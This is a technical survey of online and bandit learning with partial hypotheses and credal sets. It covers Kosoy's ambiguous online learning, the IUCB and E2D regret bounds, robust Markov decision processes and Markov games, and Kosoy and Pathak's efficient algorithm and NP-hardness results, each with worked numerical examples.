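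In each round, the learner sees an instance x, predicts a set of labels, and then sees the actual label y. The prediction is correct if it contains y and no label outside h(x), the set of labels that the true hypothesis allows. The learner is overconfident if it excludes the label that occurs, and underconfident if it allows a label outside h(x). It notices only overconfidence. An ordinary probability model would also have to include the probability that the driver presses the pedal. Kosoy argues that such probabilities may have no clear meaning when the process keeps changing, and that they can be much harder to learn than the set of possibilities.

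Depending on the hypothesis class, the lowest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N.

A finite class of k hypotheses belongs to the first group, and the learner makes at most k − 1 mistakes. Kosoy's example amounts to a machine with k buttons that light a green or a red lamp. One unknown button always gives green, while the others can give either colour. With 1,000 buttons, an adversary can force 999 mistakes within a million rounds, but never more than 999. In ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis allows a single label and one of them is true, the learner makes at most 9 mistakes with 1,000 hypotheses.

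If the machine has infinitely many buttons, the number of mistakes grows like √N. In 10,000 rounds, a simple strategy makes at most 200 mistakes. The learner allows both colours for the first 100 presses of any button. If that button has given only green by then, the learner predicts green alone until it sees red there. At the special button, it is underconfident at most 100 times. At any other button, it is overconfident at most once, and only after 100 presses, so this can happen at most 100 times. An adversary can force at least 100 mistakes on any deterministic learner by pressing one button and showing green until the learner rules out red, then showing red and moving on to a new button. If the learner never rules out red, that button may be the special one, and every prediction there was a mistake.

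The linear case arises when past labels give no information about new instances, for example if each button can have any set of colours. The adversary presses a new button in every round. The learner is wrong if it allows both colours when the true hypothesis allows only one, or if it predicts one colour and the other appears. The adversary can therefore make the learner wrong in all N rounds.

The middle case exists because the learner sees one label rather than the whole allowed set. If it saw the set after every round, it could allow both colours at each new button, remember what it had seen, and make only one mistake on the machine with infinitely many buttons. In general, Kosoy shows that the √N pattern occurs when seeing full sets would give a constant bound but seeing single labels does not.

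Her algorithm for large finite classes discards any hypothesis that rules out an observed label. For each remaining hypothesis, it counts how often the learner would have been underconfident if that hypothesis were true, and gives more weight to hypotheses with higher counts. It then allows a label only if hypotheses with enough of the total weight allow it. The learner cannot see its underconfidence mistakes, but this weighting keeps the count from growing large for any single hypothesis.

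Partial concept classes, an earlier idea, are a special case. A partial concept gives one label to some instances and is undefined on the rest. If it is true, the undefined instances never occur, so in Kosoy's setting their set of allowed labels is empty. A partial concept therefore restricts which instances the learner will see, while the copying rule or the car's physics leaves some labels undetermined.

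Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, also use hypotheses that allow several labels, but their learner has to give just one acceptable answer, which suits tasks such as replying to a prompt. If the car is at a standstill, "it stays still" would be an acceptable answer whatever the driver did next. In Kosoy's setting, that prediction is a mistake if the car pulls away.

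Pour and colleagues compare three kinds of feedback: one correct label, one correct label plus whether the learner's own answer was correct, and the full set of correct labels. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference matters even when learning from a batch of independent examples. Its example is a class of hypotheses over three labels. All but one of the hypotheses accept label 1 on every input, together with either 2 or 3, depending on the input. The remaining hypothesis accepts 2 and 3 on every input but never accepts 1.

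The learner can identify which kind of hypothesis is true from one full set of correct labels, and can then give the same answer forever. But a demonstrator who shows one correct label at a time might never show label 1. The learner then cannot tell whether 1 is acceptable, and if it avoids 1, it has to guess between 2 and 3 on every new input. This class is therefore not learnable from single labels. Hanneke and colleagues trace the difficulty to data that fit several hypotheses at once. If the correct sets have at most ℓ labels and there are finitely many labels overall, a class is learnable from single labels exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ + 1 of its hypotheses are learnable from full sets.

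Learning is easier in one respect under Appel and Kosoy's definition of regret, because the learner observes its own rewards. It does not need to find out which outcomes were possible but never happened, as long as it gets the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees.

### How much realizability remains?

All these guarantees still require a true hypothesis in the class. This requirement is much weaker than before, because a simple partial hypothesis can be true of a world far too complex for the learner to describe. For example, a sequence built to contradict a given computable predictor at every step still satisfies the hypothesis that each bit is arbitrary but does not depend on the coin the learner tosses to predict it. A learner who predicts by tossing the coin gets about half the bits right, which is all this hypothesis guarantees.

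The requirement can always be met trivially, because the vacuous hypothesis, which allows every distribution after every action, is true in all environments. But if every action has a possible outcome with reward 0, this hypothesis has a maximin value of 0 and any learner has zero regret against it. The guarantee is only as strong as the sharpest true hypothesis in the class. Suppose the odd bits are all 1, but the copying rule is the sharpest true hypothesis available. A learner could then guess every bit correctly, but one that gets only three quarters right still meets the guarantee.

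A sharp hypothesis is also easier to falsify. If the copying rule fails even once in a million pairs, it is false, and the guarantee of ¾ no longer follows from it. Requiring each copy to succeed with a probability of at least 0.99 does not fully solve this, because an adversary might choose the rounds in which copying is certain to fail. A safer hypothesis allows up to 10 failures anywhere in each block of 1,000 pairs. This lowers the guaranteed reward only from 0.75 to 0.745 per pair. The class can include several such hypotheses with different tolerances, so that the learner's guarantee comes from the tightest true one. The modeller still has to think of the copying rule or choose a class large enough to include it.

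When only weak hypotheses are true, a learner can try to do nearly as well as the best false one, as in ordinary agnostic learning. Pour and colleagues show that this can fail if the learner sees only one correct label per round. They measure regret against the hypothesis whose predicted set most often equals the true set of correct labels. For one class of three hypotheses, this regret can grow linearly with the number of rounds, T. For the same class, regret stays below a constant if the learner sees the full set of correct labels each round. If it sees one correct label and whether its own answer was right, regret grows at most like √(T log T) for any class in which it would make a bounded number of mistakes if some hypothesis were true.

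The result also depends on what counts as a good hypothesis. Pour and colleagues consider a more generous benchmark that counts a hypothesis as right if all the labels it predicts are correct, even if it misses others. Suppose the two hypotheses are "label 1" and "label 2", one of them is correct in every round, and the only label shown each round is another correct one, drawn at random from 3 to 100. The true hypothesis makes no mistakes under this benchmark, but the labels shown don't help the learner identify it, so the learner's regret over T rounds is at least T/2.

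Kosoy assumes throughout *Ambiguous Online Learning* that some hypothesis in the class is true. She reports that preliminary attempts to drop this assumption suggest the classical methods do not apply.

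## Which regret bounds have been proved for partial hypotheses?

A learner with partial hypotheses plays a repeated game against an adversary, who controls everything that the true hypothesis leaves open. Kosoy first called this game an imprecise bandit, and Kosoy and Pathak now call it a robust bandit. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner chooses an action.
2. The adversary, who knows this action and the history so far, picks a distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to the action.
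3. The learner observes an outcome from that distribution and works out its reward.

The learner sees neither the credal set nor the adversary's choice. Its regret is its shortfall from the maximin value of the true hypothesis, added up over T rounds. Ordinary bandits with fixed reward distributions are the special case in which every credal set contains a single distribution.

If there are only a few actions, the Exp3 algorithm solves this problem. It does nearly as well as any fixed action, and one of those actions guarantees the maximin value in every round. Its regret bound of 679 for 10 actions and 10,000 rounds therefore applies here. But the bound grows with the number of actions, so a learner with very many actions needs hypotheses that relate the actions to each other.

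*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the third road are constant but unknown. How residents divide their trips depends on the weather, the films and the lights.

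A hypothesis consists of two numbers. If the first is 0.8, the credal set contains every distribution in which beach and cinema trips add up to 0.8 on average. The learner can estimate this total by counting cars, even if the split between the two destinations never settles. Exp3 doesn't help, because there are infinitely many timings and drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a light's duration crosses a threshold.

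### Optimism with linear constraints

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), works for hypotheses of this linear kind. Each hypothesis is a point in a Z-dimensional space. For each action, it imposes W linear equations on the expected outcome, whose coefficients depend linearly on the point. The reward must be convex in the outcome and must not change faster than the outcome does. A hypothesis can also constrain the spread of the rewards if the outcome includes the square of the reward as an extra coordinate.

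Kosoy reports that regret bounds are often poor when hypotheses are inequalities on the expected reward. For example, suppose that actions and hypotheses are directions in a 20-dimensional space. Under hypothesis θ, the average reward for action x is at least the cosine of the angle between x and θ, so the maximin value is 1. The adversary can give a reward of 0.9 for every action more than 26 degrees away from θ. Each time the learner tries such an action, it gets 0.1 less than the maximin value and rules out less than one ten-millionth of the possible directions. If the average reward had to equal the cosine, 20 well-chosen actions would be enough to determine θ, apart from noise.

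IUCB keeps a set of hypotheses that it has not yet ruled out, and repeats the following cycle:

1. It picks the remaining hypothesis with the highest maximin value.
2. It takes the best action under that hypothesis again and again, and averages the outcomes.
3. Once the average is precise enough to shrink the set substantially in some direction, it discards the hypotheses that don't fit and starts a new cycle.

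This optimism is safe because the hypothesis the learner picks has a maximin value at least as high as the true one's, as long as the true hypothesis is still in the set. If the average outcome satisfies the chosen hypothesis's equations, the learner earns about that value or more and has little regret. Otherwise, the learner can discard the hypothesis. After τ rounds of a cycle, the margin of error is proportional to 1/√τ. The cycle ends when some remaining hypothesis is at least 2(Z + 1) margins away from fitting the average. Each cycle then removes at least a fixed fraction of the set's volume. After enough cycles, the set is so thin in one direction that the learner can treat it as having one dimension fewer. The set can lose a dimension this way at most Z times, so the number of cycles that matter is about Z², up to logarithmic factors.

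Kosoy's bound on the regret, without constants, logarithms and a smaller term, is

(R/S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T.

R and S describe the geometry of the hypothesis class. R limits how much an error in the average outcome can affect the learner's estimate of the hypothesis. If the average is off by 0.01, the true hypothesis lies within 0.01R of the hypotheses that fit that average exactly. R is at most 2 if every hypothesis fully determines the expected outcome, as in an ordinary linear bandit.

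S is the sine of the shallowest angle at which a hypothesis's equations meet the edge of the space of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible expected outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis allows only those on one line. S is 1 if the line passes through the centre and 0 if it only touches the edge. When it only touches the edge, an average outcome can lie within 0.01 of the line but 0.14 away from the one point that the hypothesis allows, so the learner could lose up to 0.14 per round even though the data almost satisfy the equation. S is 1 for hypotheses that fix the probability of a single event, and at least 1/n for those that fix the probabilities of n logically independent events.

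Kosoy's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), proves lower bounds showing that regret must depend on R, S and Z. For R and S, no bound of the form "constant times T raised to a power below 1" can hold if it leaves them out. Nobody knows whether W is necessary. For ordinary linear bandits, Kosoy's bound gives Z²√T, while the best possible regret is about Z√T, so the power of Z is too high in at least this case. The thesis also proves that regret grows only with the logarithm of T when there is a positive gap between the best action and the others.

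One of Kosoy's examples shows how large the bound can be. Each month, a doctor chooses the doses of several drugs for a patient with three possible symptoms. Five unknown constants determine how two of the symptoms respond to the treatment, while the third is unpredictable, and the hypotheses don't constrain it. Here S is 1, R is at most 12, Z is 10 and W is 5, so the bound is about 4,600√T. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the average shortfall, 4,600/√T, drops below 1, which takes about 21 million months. IUCB may do much better in practice.

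### Regret now against information later

IUCB depends on linear structure, but in a 2025 Conference on Learning Theory paper, Appel and Kosoy developed a theory for partial hypotheses of any form. They started from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary probability models. It measures how well a learner can balance regret now against information that will reduce regret later.

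Suppose the learner's current belief M̄ gives a probability distribution over outcomes for each action, and it draws its next action from a distribution p. For a rival model M, let f_M(a) be the expected reward of action a and V(M) the reward of the best action. The coefficient is

min over p, max over M of V(M) − E[f_M(a)], where M ranges over models with E[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε².

D is the Hellinger distance. Its square, D²(μ, ν) = ½ Σ (√μ(o) − √ν(o))², is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. A model that satisfies the condition makes almost the same predictions as the belief for the actions the learner is likely to take, so the next round will do little to distinguish them. The learner therefore needs low regret under all such models. If a model makes clearly different predictions, the learner can accept some regret under it, because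 the outcome will help distinguish it from the belief.

Suppose a learner believes that lever 1 pays out with probability 0.5 and lever 2 with probability 0.3. Its only other model differs in giving lever 2 a probability of 0.7. If the other model is true and the learner always pulls lever 1, it loses an average of 0.2 per round and never finds out. The squared distance between the two predictions for lever 2 is 0.083, so with ε² = 0.001 the learner gets enough information by pulling lever 2 in 1.2 per cent of rounds. If its current belief is right, it loses an average of only 0.0024 per round by doing this.

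### Three changes for credal sets

Appel and Kosoy first had to change the distance. A true partial hypothesis may allow many distributions that never occur, so the learner should not expect its belief to match the whole credal set. They define the distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ as

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

This distance is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. For example, a learner's belief that a coin is fair is at distance zero from the hypothesis that the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. The distance in the other direction is positive, because the hypothesis also allows biased coins. A symmetric distance would count vagueness as an error even when the data fit the hypothesis perfectly.

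The regret term also changed. For a partial hypothesis, f_M(a) is only the lowest expected reward that M allows, and the environment may give more. The new term is V(M) − E[f_M̄(a)], which compares the maximin value of M with the reward the learner expects under its belief. The learner's regret then also depends on whether its belief overestimates the reward it will get.

Foster and colleagues' algorithm for the original coefficient gave no guarantee about hypotheses beyond the cutoff ε². Appel and Kosoy's "fuzzy" coefficient replaces the cutoff with weights. The maximum is now over all weightings of the hypotheses in which the weights sum to at most one and the weighted average of the squared distances is at most ε². A hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² can have a weight of one half, so half of its regret counts.

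The weights lead to a short proof of the main bound. Let c be the fuzzy coefficient and dₜ the squared distance from the learner's belief in round t to the true hypothesis M, averaged over the action it might take. If dₜ is at most ε², M can have a weight of one, so the regret term is at most c. If dₜ is larger, M can have a weight of ε²/dₜ, so the regret term is at most c × dₜ/ε². In both cases it is at most c(1 + dₜ/ε²). Suppose the distances add up to at most β over T rounds, and the learner sets ε² = β/T. The regret terms then add up to at most

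c × (T + β/ε²) = 2cT.

The algorithm that achieves this is called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D. In each round it gets a belief from an estimator, finds the distribution p that minimises the fuzzy coefficient for that belief, and draws an action from p. It then passes the outcome to the estimator and drops any hypothesis whose total distance has exceeded β. Its regret is at most

2cT + α + 2δT,

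where α limits how much the beliefs overestimate the rewards in total, and δ is the probability that one of the estimator's guarantees fails. If δ is 1/√T, the last term is only 2√T.

### Beliefs from a prediction market

E2D needs an estimator whose total error grows slowly even when the adversary keeps changing its behaviour. An average of past outcomes may not work, because its overestimates of the reward can grow in proportion to T. Appel and Kosoy's estimator instead imitates a prediction market, an idea they took partly from work by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues on reasoning about unproved mathematical claims.

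Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor with some initial wealth. In every round, the estimator sets the market's odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. These odds are the learner's belief. If they lie within a hypothesis's credal set, its bettor stays out of the market. If not, the bettor backs the distribution μ in its set that is closest to the market's odds m. When outcome o occurs, the estimator multiplies this bettor's wealth by

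√(μ(o)/m(o)) + D²(m, μ).

Suppose the market gives heads a probability of 0.5, while a hypothesis requires at least 0.8. The bettor for that hypothesis has its wealth multiplied by 1.316 after heads and by 0.684 after tails. The bet is fair at the market's odds, but if heads has a probability of 0.8, the bettor's wealth typically grows by about 15 per cent per round. With 1,000 hypotheses, each bettor starts with 1/2,000 of the total wealth. If the odds never moved, this bettor would own everything after about 53 rounds. Since no bettor can own more than the total, the odds have to move towards the hypothesis.

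By the same argument, the total squared distance between the beliefs and any true hypothesis is at most ln(2N/δ) for N hypotheses, except with probability δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.01, this bound is 12.2, however many rounds there are. It is similar to the Bayesian mixture's bound of ln(1/w), but it also holds for partial hypotheses.

A learner with low error in this sense can still be overoptimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis is that a lever pays at least 0.7, the lever pays 0.8, and the learner keeps believing that it pays 0.9. The distance from the belief to the hypothesis is always zero, but the learner overestimates its reward by 0.1 in every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, with about half the initial wealth, who profits when the market overestimates rewards. This limits the total overestimate to order √T, or at most 470 over 10,000 rounds with δ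 = 0.01.

For an infinite class, the estimator uses finitely many hypotheses, chosen so that every hypothesis in the class is close to one of them. It widens their credal sets slightly, so that whenever a hypothesis in the class is true, a widened hypothesis close to it is also true. The error then grows with the logarithm of T and with the dimension of the class.

Applied to Kosoy's linear setting with finite sets of actions and outcomes, this theory removes one factor of Z from the regret bound. Up to logarithmic factors, the fuzzy coefficient is at most (R/S) × √(WZ) × ε, and the estimator's total error is about Z, so ε is about √(Z/T). Multiplying the coefficient by T gives a regret of

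(R/S) × Z × √(WT).

The earlier bound for this case was (R/S) × Z² × √(WT). The new bound matches the best possible dependence on Z in ordinary linear bandits. If the doctor in Kosoy's example chooses from a finite list of doses, the bound is about 268√T. It guarantees nothing for the first 72,000 months, which is still 6,000 years.

### Which classes are learnable?

Appel and Kosoy call a class power-law learnable if some algorithm has regret of at most a constant times T^q against every hypothesis in it, for some q below 1. E2D learns the class in this sense if the fuzzy coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and a good enough estimator exists. No algorithm can learn the class if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

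For example, suppose one of infinitely many levers always pays 1 and the others pay nothing, and the learner currently believes that none of them pays. Any distribution over its next action gives some levers almost no chance of being chosen. The hypothesis that one of these is the good lever predicts almost the same outcomes as the learner's belief, but the learner's regret under it is 1. The coefficient therefore stays at 1 however small ε is, and the class is not learnable.

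The theory is less precise about how fast a learner can learn. Ignoring estimation error and logarithms, Appel and Kosoy's bounds compare as follows:

| Fuzzy coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

In the middle row, the best achievable regret after a million rounds could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 32,000. By contrast, Foster and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for ordinary models nearly match.

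### Robust Markov decision processes

In the games so far, an action affects only the current round. A Markov decision process also has a state, such as a robot's position, and the current state and action determine a probability distribution over the reward and the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the state and action instead determine a credal set, from which nature picks a distribution at every step. For the household robot, nature would decide where the people go.

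Most research on learning in such processes assumes that each credal set is a ball of all distributions within some distance of a central one, and that the learner trains on data from these central distributions. For example, an engineer might train a robot in a simulator, then deploy it in a physical environment that differs from the simulator by a limited amount. This requires an accurate simulator, so it only moves the realizability assumption from the world to the simulator. Appel and Kosoy's learner has no simulator and doesn't know the credal sets, so it has to learn what it can rely on by acting in its environment. They cite one earlier paper with a learner of this kind, but each credal set in that paper is either a single distribution or already known to the learner.

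To apply E2D, they treat an episode of H steps as one round, in which the action is a policy and the outcome is the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The class of all robust processes with a given number of states and actions is too large for the estimator, so they replace it with a class of simpler hypotheses. For each state and step, a simple hypothesis recommends one action and gives a single inequality of the form

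expected reward + expected value of f(next state) ≥ c.

The substitute allows anything to happen after the other actions. If f is the maximin value of the remaining steps and c is the value of the current state, these inequalities are all the learner needs to guarantee the maximin value. Every robust process has such a substitute, which is true whenever the original is. Low regret against the substitute implies low regret against the original, so the learner never has to find out the full credal sets.

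From here on, S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The coefficient is of order √(HSA) × ε, and the estimator's total error is about HS², up to logarithms. E2D's regret over T episodes is therefore about

H × √(S³AT).

### Comparison with Markov games

A robust Markov decision process is equivalent to a two-player game in which nature is the opponent. Tian and colleagues proved that competing with the best policy in hindsight can take exponentially many episodes. They also gave an algorithm that competes with the minimax value of the game, with regret of about H² × (SAT²)^(1/3). Appel and Kosoy's bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. Their bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶, the point at which the two formulas are equal.

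This comparison is too favourable to the new bound because the two papers scale rewards differently. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, while Appel and Kosoy assume that nature can always hold the learner's expected remaining reward to at most 1. If we rescale Tian and colleagues' bound to match, it loses one factor of H, and the crossover moves to S⁷A episodes. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is 50 million episodes instead of 50. After a million episodes, the older bound guarantees an average regret of at most about 0.37 per episode, and the newer one at most 0.71.

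The benchmarks also differ, because both players move simultaneously in Tian and colleagues' game, whereas nature can respond to the learner's current action in a robust Markov decision process. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* that this makes Appel and Kosoy's benchmark weaker, so Appel and Kosoy's √T rate does not carry over to the simultaneous game. In matching pennies, for instance, a player who tosses a coin wins half the time if the opponent moves simultaneously. If the opponent moves second, the player can be made to lose every time, so the guaranteed value is zero and regret against it is easy to avoid.

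A stronger benchmark for the simultaneous game is the value the learner could guarantee if the opponent could use, in each state, only the ways of playing it actually used there. If the opponent never changes its policy, this benchmark equals the reward of the best response to that policy. An algorithm proposed for this benchmark has regret over T episodes that grows like √(LT) if the opponent changes policy L times, and never faster than T^(2/3), ignoring factors other than L and T. With 10 changes in a million episodes, these rates are about 3,200 and 10,000.

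The T^(2/3) rate arises because these algorithms learn separately in each state and pass estimates of future losses back to earlier states. Suppose an opponent causes no loss at the second step for the first 990,000 of a million episodes, and a loss of 1 in each of the remaining 10,000. A running average of the second-step loss never rises above 0.01, so the estimates passed to the first-step learner over those last 10,000 episodes add up to at most 100, although the real loss is 10,000. Giving more weight to recent episodes makes the estimates respond faster but also makes them noisier.

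In their later paper on near-optimal regret, Liu and colleagues avoid this problem with an algorithm that considers many complete tables of predicted losses at once. It combines their corresponding policies and checks the predictions against the total loss of whole episodes. Its regret bound is about H^(3/2) × S × √(AT), even against the stronger benchmark, where S counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur. With 10 states at each of 10 steps, 5 actions, and rewards on Appel and Kosoy's scale, this bound and theirs are both about 707√T.

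The table lists the main bounds without constants and logarithms. In the first two rows, "sine" is Kosoy's geometric parameter S.

| Result | Assumptions | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| IUCB (Kosoy) | Linear equations on the expected outcome; infinitely many actions allowed | Maximin value | (R/sine) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T |
| E2D for linear bandits (Appel and Kosoy) | The same equations, with finite sets of actions and outcomes | Maximin value | (R/sine) × Z × √(WT) |
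| E2D for robust Markov decision processes (Appel and Kosoy) | Finitely many states and actions; unknown credal sets | Maximin value when nature sees each action | H × √(S³AT) |
| Markov games (Tian and colleagues) | Finitely many states and actions; simultaneous moves; opponent's actions unseen | Minimax value of the game | H² × (SAT²)^(1/3) |
| Markov games (Liu and colleagues) | The same, with S counting states over all steps | Value against the opponent's actual ways of playing | H^(3/2) × S × √(AT) |

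Neither E2D nor Liu and colleagues' later algorithm is guaranteed to run in a reasonable time. The bounds for Markov processes and games also depend on the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation. A robot that keeps track of 30 yes-no facts about a house has about a billion states, so the bound H × √(S³AT) guarantees nothing until the number of episodes T exceeds 10²⁷. Kosoy suggests looking for bounds that depend on the dimension of the hypothesis class instead, as the bounds for linear bandits do.

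## Can these learners be run in reasonable time?

A learner can need few observations and still be impossible to run, because a regret bound limits how much reward it loses but not how much computation it does in each round. Appel and Kosoy's E2D algorithm has low regret in robust Markov decision processes, but it has to choose among whole policies. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, there are 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁷⁰. E2D's estimator also keeps an imaginary bettor for every hypothesis.

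Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size n of its input, growing like n² or n³ instead of 2ⁿ. Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in the number of rounds T and the length n of the problem's description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in n times T^q, for some fixed q below 1. If regret only had to grow more slowly than T eventually, a learner that needs 2ⁿ steps of computation could qualify by playing arbitrarily for the first 2ⁿ rounds, because by then 2ⁿ steps would be polynomial in the number of rounds. With n = 50, that learner would do nothing useful for about the first 10¹⁵ rounds.

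Planning means finding the best action when the hypothesis is known. If the hypothesis is partial, the best action is the one with the highest worst-case expected reward. A learner has to find a good action without being told the hypothesis.

### An efficient learner for linear constraints

Kosoy and Pathak study a linear case of the robust bandit game. An action x is a point in one ball, an outcome y is a point in another, and the reward is a weighted sum of their coordinates. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations,

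Cy + Bx + d = 0,

that the mean outcome of action x must satisfy. The learner knows the balls and the reward weights but not B, C or d.

The hypotheses must also satisfy a non-tangency condition. For a fixed S between 0 and 1, any solution of the equations at distance δ outside the outcome ball must lie within δ/S of some allowed outcome. This excludes hypotheses whose solutions only touch the edge of the ball, for which Kosoy's sine parameter is zero.

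Their first algorithm combines each action and outcome into one vector, (1, x, y). If y is an allowed mean, this vector lies in a fixed flat subspace that the true equations determine. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of plausible vectors, which starts as a tiny ball around the origin. It then plays in blocks of n rounds:

1. If some action has no plausible outcome, the learner plays it for the whole block. Otherwise, it plays the action whose lowest reward over its plausible outcomes is highest.
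2. It averages the block's outcomes.
3. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include it.

Suppose an action is a number between −1 and 1, the mean outcome is always half the action, and the reward is the outcome. The learner tries action 1 and sees an average near 0.5, so the ellipsoid becomes a needle along (1, 1, 0.5). Action −1 still has no plausible outcome, so the learner might try it next and see an average near −0.5. The ellipsoid is now a thin disc, and every action has plausible outcomes, all close to the true mean. From then on the learner plays actions at or near 1 and earns about 0.5 per round, the maximin value.

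If the equations leave the adversary some freedom, it may never use the outcomes with the lowest rewards. The learner then never finds out that those outcomes are possible, but it loses no reward as a result. If the adversary starts using them later, the block's average falls outside the ellipsoid and the learner stretches the ellipsoid. The adversary also gains nothing by switching distributions within a block, because if each distribution's mean satisfies the linear equations, so does the average of those means.

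### From T^(2/3) to √T

The average of n outcomes is typically within about 1/√n of the true mean, so the ellipsoid extends only about that far from the true subspace. The non-tangency condition then ensures that the lowest plausible reward of any action is at most about 1/√n below what the action guarantees. If a block's average lands inside the ellipsoid, the learner has earned at least the lowest plausible reward of the action it chose. It chose an action for which this reward was highest, so it is at most about 1/√n per round below the maximin value. Over T rounds, the shortfall adds up to at most about T/√n.

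A block whose average lands outside the ellipsoid can cost up to n. But each stretch multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by more than √2, and the volume is limited, so there are only about log n such blocks. Without constants and logarithms, the total regret is

n + T/√n.

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. Over a million rounds, the sum is about 33,000 for n = 1,000, 20,000 for n = 10,000 and 103,000 for n = 100,000. The two terms are equal when n = T^(2/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3).

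This algorithm always finishes a block, even if the first few outcomes already show that the ellipsoid is wrong. Kosoy and Pathak's second algorithm can stop early. Let p(x, y) be the squared distance of (1, x, y) from the centre of the ellipsoid, on a scale where the boundary is at 1. The learner gives each action the score

U(x) = min over all outcomes y of r(x, y) + λ p(x, y),

where r is the reward and λ > 0 sets the size of the penalty for implausible outcomes. It plays the action with the highest score and updates the average outcome ȳ after every round. After k rounds, it ends the block if k × p(x, ȳ) has reached 1. A large surprise ends the block almost at once, while a small discrepancy lets it continue. The learner then stretches the ellipsoid, giving longer blocks more weight because their averages are more precise.

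The bound rests on a short calculation. With high probability, the reward r(x, y) is at most c√p below what action x guarantees, where c depends on the dimensions, S, the reward weights and logarithms of T. Adding the penalty λp reduces this gap to c√p − λp, which is at most c²/(4λ) whatever p is. Every action's score is therefore at most c²/(4λ) below its guaranteed reward, and the highest score is at most that far below the maximin value. It follows that a block of k rounds has regret of at most

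λ × k p(x, ȳ) + k c²/(4λ).

The stopping rule keeps k p(x, ȳ) at 4 or below, so the first term is at most 4λ per block, however long the block is, and there are about log T blocks. Up to logarithms and factors that do not depend on T, the total is λ + T/λ, which is 2√T when λ = √T. Over a million rounds that is 2,000, compared with 20,000 for the first algorithm. No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found this improvement after they proved the T^(2/3) bound.

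The other factors can be large. With 10-dimensional actions and outcomes, S = 1/2, and a reward that depends only on the outcome and ranges from −1 to 1, the bound is about 1,900√T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so it guarantees nothing for roughly the first 900,000 rounds.

### Turning a max-min problem into a quadratic program

At the start of each block, the learner must find the action with the highest score, where each score is a minimum over outcomes. It cannot try every action because there are infinitely many. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum, so the learner can solve a single maximisation problem.

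They first write the penalty as a maximum of simpler functions. In one dimension, u² is the highest value of 2zu − z² over all numbers z. If u is 3, for example, z = 3 gives 9 and every other z gives less. Similarly, λp(x, y) is the maximum over vectors z of an expression that is linear in y. The score is now a minimum over y of a maximum over z, and a minimax theorem allows the two to change places. The minimum over y is then easy, because the lowest value of a linear function b·y on the unit ball is −‖b‖, where ‖b‖ is the length of b. The learner is left with the problem of maximising

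a·x + z₀ + z₁·x − ‖b + z₂‖ − zᵀVz/(4λ)

over x and z together. Here a and b are the reward weights, V is the matrix that describes the ellipsoid, and z₀, z₁ and z₂ are the parts of z that match 1, x and y.

The product z₁·x can create several separate peaks, so simple hill-climbing may fail. But once an extra variable replaces the length ‖b + z₂‖, the objective and constraints are all quadratic, and there are six constraints whatever the dimensions. Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that such problems can be solved approximately in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed. The approximation is good enough here, because an error of 1/T per round adds at most 1 to the total regret. Polynomial time can still be slow, and Kosoy and Pathak don't say how large the polynomial is.

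### Small changes that make the problem hard

The method depends on round shapes. A ball needs one quadratic constraint in any dimension, while a cube needs two inequalities per dimension. Kosoy and Pathak show that the limitation comes partly from the problem itself, since several small changes to it make it NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give one for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

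Most of their proofs show that planning is hard, then reduce planning to learning to show that learning is hard too. Suppose we have an efficient learner and want to plan for a known hypothesis. We can run the learner in a simulation, answering each action with the worst outcome that the hypothesis allows. If its regret is low, its actions come close to the maximin value on average, so we can use the action from a randomly chosen round. If the average shortfall is 0.003, that action is within 0.01 of the best with probability at least 70 per cent. An efficient learner would thus give us an efficient planner, provided that we can compute the worst outcome for any given action.

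When the actions form a cube instead of a ball, Kosoy and Pathak encode MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each node i has a coordinate xᵢ between −1 and 1, and an action's guaranteed reward rises with the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links. The best action is at a corner of the cube, where each link contributes 4 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so finding this corner solves MAX-CUT. With 30 nodes, the cube has about a billion corners, although 60 inequalities are enough to describe it.

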